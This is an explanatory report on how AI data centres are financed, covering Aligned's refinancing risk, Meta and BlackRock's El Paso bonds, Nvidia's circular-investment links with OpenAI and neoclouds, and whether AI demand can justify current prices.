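Data centre leases can last much longer than the loans behind them. KBRA (2026) reported that the leases at 12 data centres belonging to Aligned's rival QTS had initial terms of 15 to 20 years. Aligned's March 2026 facility has an initial term of three years, and the company expects to repay its July notes within five. Unless it sells buildings or uses other cash, it will have to borrow again to repay these debts. This exposes it to refinancing risk, the possibility that it can borrow only on worse terms or not at all.

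Suppose a data centre worth $1.5 billion has a $1 billion loan at 6% interest and earns $100 million a year after running costs. If all of that goes to the lender, the loan will be repaid in just under 16 years, well within a 20-year lease. But if the loan falls due after five years, the owner will still owe about $775 million.

The owner then needs a new loan. If interest rates have risen to 9%, the yearly interest on $775 million is $70 million, compared with $46 million at the old rate. If the building's value has also fallen to $1.1 billion and lenders will lend only 60% of that, the owner can borrow at most $660 million. The owner has to find another $115 million, sell the building or negotiate with the existing lender, even though the tenant has never missed a payment.

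Refinancing is routine while lenders are confident. When the data centre operator DataBank issued notes in February 2026, it repaid three classes of notes from 2021, according to KBRA. The new notes and DataBank's remaining older ones are secured by the same 36 data centres, so the company replaced some of its lenders without having to sell the buildings.

Aligned's facility falls due in March 2029, or in March 2031 if the company uses both one-year extensions, which usually require the borrower to meet certain conditions. The July notes reach their anticipated repayment date around the middle of 2031. If Aligned used both extensions and drew the whole facility, it could have to refinance up to $3.8 billion within a few months.

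Aligned can reduce this risk by refinancing early, as it did with part of the July proceeds, and its owners can contribute more money. Missing the date on the notes is also less serious than missing a payment on an ordinary loan. But the Consortium's funds cannot own Aligned forever, and the loans are so short that Aligned would probably have to refinance most of its debts at least twice if a fund kept it for ten years.

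### Meta's El Paso data centre

On the day Aligned announced its notes, Meta and BlackRock announced a venture to develop a one-gigawatt campus in El Paso, Texas, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, BlackRock partner on US$14 billion El Paso data centre* (2026). The campus is separate from Aligned, but BlackRock is again using a large amount of debt, this time for a single tenant.

Funds managed by BlackRock own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. In its announcement, Meta put the development cost at about $14 billion and said that $12.5 billion of debt would fund part of BlackRock's investment. BlackRock's 80% share of the cost is about $11.2 billion, which is $1.3 billion less than the debt. The announcement does not explain the difference, but the extra debt may be for interest and fees before the campus starts to open in 2028.

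A company that BlackRock controls is the borrower for Meta's El Paso data centre, and the investors who bought its bonds are the lenders. Stanciuc (2026), in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre*, misleadingly wrote that BlackRock lends the money, as well as owning the buildings and collecting the rent. Stanciuc also pointed out that the arrangement keeps most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet. Meta pays rent and doesn't directly owe the bondholders anything.

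The bonds run until 2048, and the borrower repays them in instalments from Meta's rent, according to *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区！Meta(META.US)拉上资管巨头贝莱德(BLK.US)，再掀AI基建军备赛* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Regular repayment over about two decades removes much of the refinancing risk that Aligned faces on its shorter debts.

However, Meta has committed to only four years of rent. It can extend the leases four times, for a possible total of 20 years. If each extension lasts four years, Meta could leave after 4, 8, 12 or 16 years, in most cases long before the rent has repaid the bonds.

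Meta therefore also gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up some or all of the shortfall if the campus is worth less than an agreed amount. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of the leases. The agreed amount starts at about $13 billion and decreases over time. If Meta left when the agreed amount was $12 billion and the campus was worth $8 billion, it would have to pay up to $4 billion, provided the guarantee's conditions were met.

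Even with this protection, demand for the bonds was modest. They attracted about $20 billion of orders, 1.6 times the amount on sale, and had to pay 2.875 percentage points more than US government bonds of similar maturity. Older bonds for a Meta data centre in Louisiana were trading at a smaller premium. Aligned's notes sold more easily in the same week, but the El Paso issue was more than ten times as large. Aligned may find it harder to borrow if it has to compete with many issues of that size.

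### Who loses first if a tenant leaves

Lenders' claims on a building come before the owners', so if a tenant leaves one of Aligned's data centres and nobody replaces it, the Consortium normally loses money first, through its equity in Aligned. How soon the lenders also lose money depends on how many other tenants support the debt and how much equity the owners have in the buildings.

| Debt | Tenants supporting it | Who loses first | Who loses next |
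|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone's loan for SLC-03 | Probably one | Aligned's owners | Insurers whose money Blackstone lent |
| Revolving facility | Tenants of six properties at the start | Aligned's owners | Insurers, pension funds and other lenders |
| July 2026 notes | 14 | Aligned's owners | Class B noteholders, then Class A |
| El Paso bonds | Meta alone | Meta, if its guarantee applies | The venture's owners, then bondholders |

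If SLC-03 lost its only client, it would have no rent. If the building cost $890 million and the loan is $600 million, its value could fall about a third below that cost and still cover the loan. Interest payments to the lenders could stop sooner, unless Aligned made them from its other income. It is not public whether Aligned guaranteed the loan, which would make the rest of the company liable for it.

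The July notes depend less on any one customer. If the 14 customers paid equal rent, losing one would reduce total rent by about 7%, and the surplus that goes to Aligned might cover the whole loss. But a few customers may pay most of the rent, and if one of them left, Class B investors could lose money too.

At El Paso, the rent and the guarantee both depend on Meta. The guarantee protects bondholders well if Meta decides it no longer needs the campus, but gives them little protection if Meta runs out of money. In that case, BlackRock's funds would lose their equity first, and the bondholders would have to find another tenant for a one-gigawatt campus or sell it. KBRA has warned that broader rights to end a lease or give up space make a landlord's income harder to predict, particularly when there is only one tenant.

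Any lenders who helped the Consortium buy Aligned would be in a weaker position than those who lent against its buildings. A purchase loan usually depends on the cash a company can distribute to its owners after paying its other debts. If a large tenant left, that cash could stop while the lenders on individual buildings still received their interest in full.

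## The charge of circular AI investment

In circular financing, a supplier's investment helps fund purchases of its own products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI company, which spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although the cash was its own. At a gross profit margin of 75%, which Nvidia earned in the quarter to 26 July 2026, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make. The chipmaker ends up with $2.5 billion less cash, but owns shares it bought for $10 billion.

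The chipmaker does well if the AI company later earns enough from its own customers to justify the price of the shares. If not, the chipmaker has in effect given the chips away. In the meantime, these sales look like any other sales, so a developer might build data centres for customers who could not have afforded the chips on their own.

In vendor finance, a supplier lends money to its customer or gives it extra time to pay. Nvidia, for example, gives some customers with strong credit between 90 days and a year to pay for large orders. The customer still has to find the money. Vendor finance becomes hard to tell from circular financing when the customer can repay only with more money from the supplier.

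Vertical integration means that one company owns several stages of production. Google designs AI chips and runs data centres that use them, but it doesn't count transfers between its own divisions as sales, so the arrangement can't inflate its revenue. Companies can also share an interest in growth. GE Vernova and NextEra Energy, which work with AIP on electricity supply, may sell more turbines and power if AI expands, but that does not mean they pay for anyone's purchases.

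### Nvidia and OpenAI

The best-known case began on 22 September 2025, when Nvidia and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a letter of intent. OpenAI would install at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The more systems OpenAI installed, the more Nvidia would have invested to help pay for the expansion.

A letter of intent usually leaves both sides free to change the main terms, and in this case the terms changed substantially. In December 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia and OpenAI still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026) quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in February that the $100 billion was "never a commitment". Nvidia took a $30 billion equity stake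 instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

Nvidia then began to back OpenAI with guarantees as well. In August 2026, Dina reported in *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* that a planned guarantee had shrunk from $250 billion to under $120 billion. The same month, Nvidia signed guarantees of up to $105 billion for the first phase of a complex in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has secured up to about 8 GW of capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026).

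If OpenAI's affiliate defaults on its leases in Ohio, Nvidia has to cover defined parts of the rent and the power bills. The guarantees take effect in nine stages as the buildings open, starting around 2028, and shrink over each 20-year lease. They end early if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating. In exchange, the site will house only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

As of December 2026, Nvidia has a $30 billion stake in OpenAI and has given a large guarantee that may never cost it anything. The guarantee has an effect similar to that of an investment, because it lets OpenAI rent space for Nvidia's chips that a landlord might otherwise refuse it.

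OpenAI is one of many companies that Nvidia supports in this way. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). Its revenue in those nine months was about $294 billion. If the companies had spent all $58.1 billion on Nvidia's products, that would have made up about a fifth of its sales. The true proportion could be lower, since some of the companies probably buy few chips, or higher, since a company with new equity can borrow more and spend the loans on chips too.

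James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because a slump would hurt its chip sales and its investments at the same time. Kress, now interim chief executive, has defended the policy. The Next Web's *Nvidia now holds $99bn in shares of the companies* reported her argument that leading AI developers have extraordinary demand for computing but outgrow their own balance sheets. Her defence works if the developers' customers eventually pay enough to cover the cost of the chips. If they don't, Nvidia's support has only delayed the fall in demand and made it larger.

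### The argument against the Aligned deal

The charge against the Aligned deal extends this reasoning from a buyer of chips to a landlord:

1. AIP's partners sell AI chips or rent out computing.
2. Their money, or their names, help to build data centres.
3. Tenants fill those data centres with the partners' products.
4. Reported demand therefore partly reflects the partners' own spending.

The claim about what the partners sell is true of Nvidia, which makes chips, and Microsoft, which rents out computing. Cisco's network equipment also goes into data centres. However, xAI mainly buys chips, and AIP's known financial backers, such as Temasek and the Kuwait Investment Authority, are investment institutions.

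If Microsoft invested in AIP and then leased a hall from Aligned, it would be helping to pay for a building it used itself. That would be a limited form of vertical integration, and Microsoft's sales would rise only if its own customers bought more computing. The charge of circularity therefore depends mostly on Nvidia, whose chips a tenant might buy to fill the building.

### How much of the money could be Nvidia's

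Nvidia has not disclosed how much, if anything, it put into AIP. According to its accounts, on 26 July 2026, five days after the purchase of Aligned closed, it held investments of $3.3 billion in what it calls "infrastructure financiers", which it did not name. Even if all of that money had gone through AIP into Aligned, it would have been about 16% of the reported $21 billion of equity.

The real share is almost certainly smaller, because Nvidia has backed other companies of this kind. For example, in an announcement by Nvidia (2026), the chief executives of the investment firm KKR described Nvidia as a founding investor in Helix Digital Infrastructure.

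Still, the true figure could be higher than 16%. The $3.3 billion covers only investments that Nvidia reports by the equity method, which companies generally use when a stake gives them influence without control. Nvidia could have recorded a small, passive stake in AIP elsewhere. It had promised another $25 billion of equity investments in AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, and some of that could be for AIP.

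These sums are small for Nvidia. In November it reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, so $3.3 billion is less than three days of sales. An investment of that size in AIP could not inflate Nvidia's revenue much.

Nvidia's reputation may be worth more to AIP than its money. Nvidia is AIP's technical adviser, and a pension fund may be more willing to invest in data centres if the leading chipmaker has advised on them. But Nvidia's reputation alone doesn't make the investment circular. If pension funds put $10 billion into AIP because Nvidia's involvement reassured them, the money at risk is theirs, so Nvidia has not paid for its own sales. There is still a real concern that the funds may have trusted Nvidia too much.

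### Aligned's known tenants

Aligned does not publish a full list of its tenants. It quotes three clients on its website: Oracle's cloud business, the neocloud Lambda, and Nutanix, which makes software for corporate computer systems. No reliable public source appears to confirm Microsoft or xAI as a tenant.

Landlords often keep their largest customers' names confidential, so Microsoft's absence from the website proves little. Data Center Frontier's *BlackRock-Led Consortium to Acquire Aligned Data Centers* (2025) says that hyperscalers make up a dominant share of Aligned's customers. Since there are only a few hyperscalers, Microsoft may well be a customer. The article also says that many members of AIP and MGX will use Aligned's services, but it cites no source for this claim, and the publisher acknowledges that an AI model helped create the article.

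More is public about Lambda, which has agreed to occupy DFW-04 in Plano. Aligned Data Centers' *Aligned and Lambda Partner to Power Next-Generation AI Infrastructure* (2025) describes the building as liquid-cooled. Its design supports Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, two recent generations of Nvidia's chips, according to the company's *Aligned Solutions*. Nvidia has also invested in Lambda, which listed it among the participants in a $480 million funding round in February 2025.

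If Lambda fills DFW-04 with Nvidia's chips, there will be some circular financing inside an Aligned building, because Nvidia's investment helps Lambda buy the chips and rent the hall that houses them. But this has nothing to do with the Consortium. Lambda received Nvidia's money in February 2025 and announced its move into DFW-04 in May, five months before the Consortium agreed to buy Aligned.

Nvidia supports neoclouds in other ways too. It has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of data centre rent for a few that it has not named. If Lambda is one of them, Nvidia may already be guaranteeing some of Aligned's rent. Nvidia has also promised to rent computing from neoclouds that buy its equipment, a commitment that shrinks as they find other customers. Osmonbekov put Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds at $32 billion in November 2026.

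If xAI became a tenant, Nvidia would have a link to it separate from AIP. Nvidia owns shares in SpaceX, as Dina reported, and SpaceX now owns xAI.

Tenants normally choose the chips in a landlord's building because they use their own servers and processors, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes. Many of Aligned's tenants probably choose Nvidia's chips, but they would probably have done so if Macquarie's funds had kept the company. The purchase of Aligned gives its tenants no money to buy chips, so it lacks an essential part of circular financing.

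### What the Consortium's money paid for

The buyers paid Aligned's previous owners for their existing equity, so the sale itself added no data halls for Aligned and no chips for its tenants.

A high price can encourage construction indirectly. The sellers may reinvest their gains in new data centres, and other developers may start projects hoping for a similar sale. But a buyer with no connection to Nvidia would have had the same effect by paying the same price.

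The $5 billion of growth capital fits the charge of circular investment better, because it is meant for expansion. If Nvidia supplied 16% of it, or about $800 million, that would pay for about 70 MW at the Joliet campus's cost of $11.1 million per megawatt. This is roughly one building of the size that Aligned is putting up at Frederick. Borrowing could fund more capacity, but the tenants would still have to pay for the chips.

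Demand for Nvidia's products in general therefore does partly reflect suppliers' own spending, but the Aligned purchase adds very little to that spending. Aligned is more exposed as a recipient, because some of its rent may come from neoclouds that depend on Nvidia's support and might stop paying if Nvidia withdrew it.

### Whether AIP's partners could get better access

Even without circular financing, the purchase could harm competition if Aligned gave AIP's partners space or terms that their rivals could not get. Data centres with a power supply are scarce. For instance, Microsoft might hear about a new campus before Google and reserve the best halls.

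Nvidia could gain a subtler advantage as AIP's technical adviser by encouraging designs that suit its own equipment better than its competitors'. Ian Fogg of the research firm CCS Insight made a similar point about Nvidia's equity investments, which he said give it some influence over the direction of companies' innovation. The risk at Aligned is probably modest, because chips from any maker need power and cooling, and Aligned offers both air and liquid cooling.

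AIP's public answer is a statement BlackRock published in March 2025, which said AIP would work with partners on an open, non-exclusive basis. The statement came seven months before AIP agreed to buy Aligned and does not mention tenants. On a narrow reading, "non-exclusive" means only that AIP can add partners and that each partner can also work with others. It does not promise outsiders the same rent or an equal chance at new space.

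The statement also provides for no independent monitor, complaints procedure or penalty to enforce its terms, and a company that lost a data hall to Microsoft would probably struggle to sue on the basis of a press release. AIP's contracts may contain firmer rules, but they are not public.

The other owners' self-interest is a stronger safeguard against cheap rent. Suppose Microsoft owned 5% of Aligned through AIP and got a $10 million annual discount on its rent. Each year it would save $10 million as a tenant and lose $500,000 as an owner, while the other owners would lose $9.5 million. MGX and BlackRock's clients would have good reason to object, as would Aligned's lenders, who rely on the rent for repayment.

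This safeguard works much less well against queue-jumping. If Microsoft paid the full market rent but always had first choice of new halls, the other owners would lose little or nothing and might welcome a dependable tenant. Yet getting power a year earlier could be worth more to Microsoft than a discount. Its largest rivals could build their own data centres or go to another landlord, but a small neocloud that needed space quickly might have no good alternative.

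Competition law offers some protection, but authorities generally have to show harm to competition in the market as a whole. That would be hard to prove against one landlord among many, unless Aligned controlled most of the available electric power in a particular area. Existing tenants are safer because their leases fix their space and rent for the full term.

There is no public evidence that Aligned has favoured AIP's partners. Nvidia's deal in Ohio, by contrast, requires the site to house almost exclusively Nvidia equipment in return for the guarantees.

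### The August 2026 financing platforms

On 10 August 2026, less than three weeks after the Aligned purchase closed, Nvidia announced a much larger plan to finance its customers. It had signed memorandums of understanding with BlackRock, Apollo, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. Together they aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. That is over 12 times Aligned's enterprise value and more than a year of Nvidia's data centre sales at their latest rate.

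Huang said he had approached only those six firms and that none had turned him down, according to Gillespie (2026). Lilly (2026) pointed out in *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion* that the memorandums were non-binding. The parties still had to negotiate final agreements, so the $500 billion was a target and investors had not yet committed it.

*Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how a platform could work. An independent company raises money and buys Nvidia's chips and the equipment around them. An AI company leases the computing capacity or commits to using it, and the independent company borrows against those payments. The asset managers then place the debt with investors, mainly insurers and pension funds.

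For some projects, Nvidia may also provide "residual-value support" of up to 25%, which protects lenders if the chips lose more value than expected. The detailed terms are not public, but if the 25% refers to the purchase price, a platform that bought $1 billion of chips could recover at most $250 million from Nvidia. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, likened this support to a price cut, because Nvidia gives up some of its profit to make its customers' borrowing cheaper.

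Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thought the plan eased the concern about circular financing because outsiders would supply most of the money. He has a point, since a lender who could lose money has a reason to check whether the AI company can pay, while a supplier may be too eager for the sale. But the more of the loss Nvidia agrees to cover, the less reason the lender has to check carefully.

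The plan could also spread the losses more widely. Thompson worried that it draws on savings whose owners want safety, such as insurance and retirement money. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) warned that the lenders are betting on steady demand for computing, which could fall if a developer found a much more efficient way to build AI. Axios also noted that older Nvidia chips have proved useful as collateral. Vivek Arya of Bank of America argued that operators can pass the chips on to one another and that Nvidia's software can extend their useful life.

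The platforms fit the definition of circular financing better than the Aligned purchase does, because they exist to pay for Nvidia's products, whereas Aligned's tenants can install whatever they like. Even so, only the part of the platforms' risk that Nvidia keeps is circular. If Nvidia supported 25% of the whole $500 billion, which it has not offered to do, its exposure would be $125 billion, slightly more than the $118 billion of guarantees that Osmonbekov reported in November.

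BlackRock is involved in both the platforms and Aligned, so a BlackRock platform could one day buy chips for a tenant in an Aligned building, with Nvidia covering part of the risk. More of Aligned's rent would then depend on Nvidia's support, even if Nvidia never invested in AIP.

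## Whether demand can support the price

When people call AI investment a bubble, they may mean that AI companies' shares are too expensive, that developers are building too many data centres, or that the Consortium paid too much for Aligned. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% on 29 October 2026, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled in the third quarter. Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that investors were worried about slower growth in Google's search business. The shares may have been too expensive, but Google still needed at least as many data centres as before.

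An investor can also overpay for a data centre even when there is no glut. Suppose a finished building earns $150 million a year after running costs, and investors want a return of 8%. A buyer who pays $3 billion earns only 5% and has overpaid, even if every data hall in the region is full. At $1.5 billion the return is 10%, and the buyer can do well even in a glut if a financially strong tenant has many years left on its lease.

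### What Fink and Way said

BlackRock's Larry Fink responded on CNBC to talk of a bubble the day before the parties announced the agreement. Goldman quoted him as saying that "there's a bubble in investing", but Fink questioned whether that was a bad thing and argued that the United States needs the investment to lead the world in AI.

This argument is about the national interest. It does not show that $40 billion was a sensible price, because a country can benefit from data centres whose owners lose money on them. Fink also had a stake in the answer, because he chairs AIP and BlackRock earns fees by investing its clients' money.

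The day after the agreement, Ben Way, head of Macquarie Asset Management, denied that the sale signalled that the data centre boom had peaked. He said in an interview that Macquarie does not own businesses forever and that AI was "certainly not at the end" (Murdoch, 2025, *Macquarie confident in AI, data centre future after US$40 billion Aligned sale*).

Way had an interest too, because Macquarie still had stakes in other data centre companies, such as VIRTUS and Netrality, and talk of a peak could have lowered their value. His firm's investments are better evidence of what it believed. On 7 October 2025, eight days before it agreed to sell Aligned, Macquarie announced that it would invest up to $5 billion with Applied Digital, another American developer. But a seller can expect an industry to grow and still think a buyer is offering too much for one company.

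The buyers have not published their valuation of Aligned. Justifying the price requires assuming that demand for computing will keep rising, sites with power will stay scarce, tenants will sign long leases and be able to pay, and the buildings will outlast several generations of chips.

### Demand for computing

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold a year. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence for that is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect buyers moving between generations of Nvidia's chips.

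Aligned rents out electrical power, however, and newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's electrical capacity roughly tripled in 2025, from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled. Demand for data halls can therefore grow quickly, but probably more slowly than sales of computing power.

People are also using AI much more. According to figures in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026), Google processed about 330 times as many tokens in May 2026 as in May 2024. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model reads and produces.

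The largest tenants have raised their spending plans during 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compared the capital expenditure that four companies expected for the year in January and in October:

| Company | Expected in January | Expected in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
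| Microsoft | More than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |

The October figures total between $720 billion and $740 billion, nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Landlords receive only part of this money, because much of it pays for chips and for data centres that the companies build themselves. Microsoft cut its $175 billion spending forecast in October because other firms were late delivering capacity to it. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

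High spending does not prove that demand will last, because companies in a race can all overspend. Suppose two companies each spend $40 billion for an even chance of dominating a market. Their chances would still be even if each spent $20 billion, but neither wants to cut its spending alone.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, models AI investment as a contest of this kind. It estimates that companies are investing about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. The estimate rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra customers.

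These estimates depend on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the revenue. They also compare investment with the level that would be best for society, so they do not predict how many data halls will stand empty. But if the model is roughly right, tenants are leasing some of their space to keep up with rivals, and those that lose may not need it later.

### Scarcity of space

Almost no finished data centre space is available in the main American markets. CBRE's *State of the Market* (2026) put vacancy there at 1.4% in the first half of 2026, a record low. The average asking rent for spaces of 10 MW or more rose 6.7% in those six months.

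Aligned has campuses in four of the eight markets CBRE covers: Northern Virginia, Dallas, Phoenix and Chicago. Those four markets together had 82.5 MW free out of about 7,900 MW, according to CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026). That is only a little more than the 72 MW capacity of the building Aligned is putting up at Frederick.

Tenants have also leased most of the space still under construction. In CBRE's eight markets, they had committed to 80.4% of it by mid-2026, up from 74.3% a year earlier. *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (Steele, 2026) reports that JLL, another property firm, counts 66 GW under construction across North America, with tenants committed to 95% of it.

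The two firms' figures for newly occupied space are much further apart. CBRE reports about 1.5 GW for the first half of 2026, and JLL reports 25 GW. JLL includes the newer markets, where most construction now takes place, and it probably also counts leases for unfinished space. Both firms earn money by arranging leases and finance for data centres, so they have an interest in describing the market as strong.

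The unleased space now under construction in CBRE's markets would not create a glut by itself. If developers finished all 7.5 GW under construction there and found no tenants for the fifth that is still available, vacancy would rise to about 9%, assuming every existing tenant stayed and every committed tenant moved in. A much higher vacancy rate would probably mean that tenants had failed or given up space.

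Vacancy is a poor early warning of falling demand because it could stay low well into a downturn. A leased data hall counts as occupied even if its chips are idle, and a tenant with a long lease keeps paying after its own business weakens.

MacCarthy expects a glut but accepts that there is a shortage now. He cites Morgan Stanley's forecast that worldwide demand will be about 56 GW in 2027, while developers add only 51 GW of capacity. For 2028, the bank forecasts 86 GW of demand and 68 GW of new capacity. MacCarthy argues that investors will go on to build more than customers need, as they did with railways and internet networks. His argument relies more on history than on current figures, and he does not predict when the shortage will end.

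High rents encourage new supply. JLL found that 77% of the capacity under construction was in what it calls frontier markets, such as West Texas and Ohio, where power and land are easier to get. But local opposition limits new supply. MacCarthy wrote that Texas and New York had halted construction of new AI data centres, and cited an estimate that developers had cancelled $260 billion of projects in 2026.

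The Consortium also bought Aligned when investors already knew that power was scarce, so the price probably included much of the benefit of that scarcity. Macquarie's early investors profited from the scarcity, but the new owners will profit in the same way only if it lasts longer or becomes more severe than investors expected at the time.

### Whether tenants can pay

JLL expects hyperscalers to account for 59% of demand in 2026, neoclouds for 11% and companies that only develop AI for 7%. These groups differ greatly in how likely they are to miss rent.

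The hyperscalers' businesses generate a lot of cash, but they are now spending it as fast as it comes in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

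A company with weak cash flow can recover by buying fewer chips and starting fewer projects, and it can usually keep paying rent on the data halls it already uses. Weak cash flow at Amazon or Google therefore threatens Aligned's planned data centres more than its finished ones.

Oracle, one of the clients Aligned quotes on its website, has less financial leeway. Oracle (2026) reported negative free cash flow of $23.7 billion for the financial year to May 2026. It also reported $638 billion of contracted future revenue, but that revenue depends on Oracle's customers being able to pay.

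Investors can insure against a borrower's default with a credit default swap. In October 2026 the yearly cost of insuring $100 of Oracle's debt for five years reached a record $2.88, according to 观察者网's *AI还在疯狂烧钱，华尔街开始担心* (2026), relaying a Reuters report. For the neocloud CoreWeave, the cost passed $10.

CoreWeave's finances show the danger of fast growth on borrowed money. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue more than doubled to $2.6 billion, but it paid $640 million in net interest and lost $626 million. By October it had nearly $50 billion of debt. A press report quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) put the chance of default within five years, as implied by the prices of credit default swaps, at more than 60%. Those prices usually overstate the actual chance because sellers of the insurance want a profit.

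CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, replied that the company had enough contracts to support its debts. The contracts were worth about $104 billion at the end of June. CoreWeave is not a known tenant of Aligned, but Lambda, another neocloud company, is one and may face similar doubts from lenders.

Many of these contracts lead back to a small number of AI developers. According to MacCarthy, Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and faces more than $600 billion in future infrastructure costs. Those costs equal about 18 years of revenue at that pace.

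The comparison exaggerates the burden, because Anthropic will pay these sums over many years and its revenue, only $1.1 billion in the first half of 2025, is growing quickly. But its costs are growing too, and its revenue has to keep rising to cover the later payments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI had made even larger commitments by late 2025, worth $1.4 trillion according to Arab News' *The AI bubble's shaky math* (2025).

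Trouble at one AI developer could spread to several other companies. JLL notes that AI companies rent from hyperscalers, which rent from neoclouds. A landlord with three tenants might therefore depend on the same AI developer for all three leases. JLL considers this a sign of scarce capacity rather than wider danger, but it can be a sign of both.

Aligned has some protection, since large investment-grade companies pay more than 90% of the rent behind its July 2026 notes. But those notes cover only four campuses, and owners often choose their safest leases for such deals. The credit quality of Aligned's other tenants is not public. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) reports that some landlords lease large amounts of space to tenants without investment-grade ratings, while others serve only the biggest technology companies. CBRE expects the difference between these two groups of landlords to become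 clear in a slowdown.

Lenders have already become more cautious. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. If lenders stay cautious, developers will build less, which would protect rents at finished data centres. But Aligned needs loans to build its planned campuses, and its weaker tenants need loans to buy chips.

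In June, the BIS warned in its annual report that disappointing returns could make investors withdraw suddenly and lead to a long slump in AI investment. Fortune (2026) reported that the BIS was also concerned about how companies finance their data centres, including through long leases from outside contractors. Tenants owe rent on these leases even if their revenue falls.

### Buildings and chips

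A data centre can outlast the computers inside it because the land, grid connection and most of the building do not depend on a particular chip. Nvidia's H100s were the leading chips in the 2023 expansion, and by late 2026 the company was shipping Rubin chips, which are two generations newer. A tenant with a 15-year lease will probably replace its chips several times.

Older data halls may not suit AI hardware. CBRE reports that server racks once needed 3 to 10 kW, little enough for air cooling, while a rack of AI chips can now need 100 kW and liquid cooling. A few such racks can use all the power available in an older hall and leave much of the floor empty. The landlord may lose little from this, because large tenants generally pay for power, not floor space.

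Converting an air-cooled data centre to liquid cooling can take more than six months, and the landlord may have to pay for the work while receiving no rent. Aligned can use air and liquid cooling in the same hall, which should make conversion easier, but it has not published what a conversion costs. A future chip could also need more cooling or stronger floors than today's designs provide.

Rising construction costs make Aligned's planned halls more expensive to build, but they help the owners of existing buildings. CBRE puts the average cost of the most demanding new data centres at $14 million to $16 million per megawatt, so a tenant may accept an older hall if it is cheaper and available immediately.

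### When a tenant does not renew

In a hypothetical example, a finished data centre has three 20 MW halls, each leased to one tenant for $150 per kilowatt a month. CBRE expects rents for small spaces to average more than $215, but large tenants usually pay less.

The three halls bring in $108 million a year. The tenants pay for their own electricity, and the owner spends $18 million a year on staff, maintenance, insurance and tax, which leaves $90 million. If buyers of such buildings want a return of 6% a year, they will pay $1.5 billion for that income.

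One tenant then leaves. Its hall stands empty for a year, and the owner has to cut the rent by 25% to find a new tenant. The last column of the table shows what happens if the other two tenants later demand the same cut.

| | All three original leases | One hall empty | One hall re-let for 25% less | All three halls at 25% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | $108 million | $72 million | $99 million | $81 million |
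| Running costs | $18 million | $18 million | $18 million | $18 million |
| Yearly income | $90 million | $54 million | $81 million | $63 million |
| Value at a 6% return | $1.5 billion | – | $1.35 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Value at a 7% return | $1.29 billion | – | $1.16 billion | $0.9 billion |

The empty year costs the owner $36 million in rent, before any spending on a refit. Once the new tenant arrives, income is 10% lower than at the start, and so is the building's value if buyers still want a 6% yield. The owner can easily survive this unless it has borrowed heavily, because debt magnifies the loss.

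The last column shows a much greater danger, which is realistic in a weak market. Channel Dive quoted CBRE's Gordon Dolven as saying that rents and vacancy had moved in exactly opposite directions for the last few years. If many halls stood empty, market rents would fall, and other tenants would use that to negotiate when their leases ended. Buyers would probably also want a higher return for the extra risk. At a 7% return, the building would be worth 40% less than at the start, even though it was full again.

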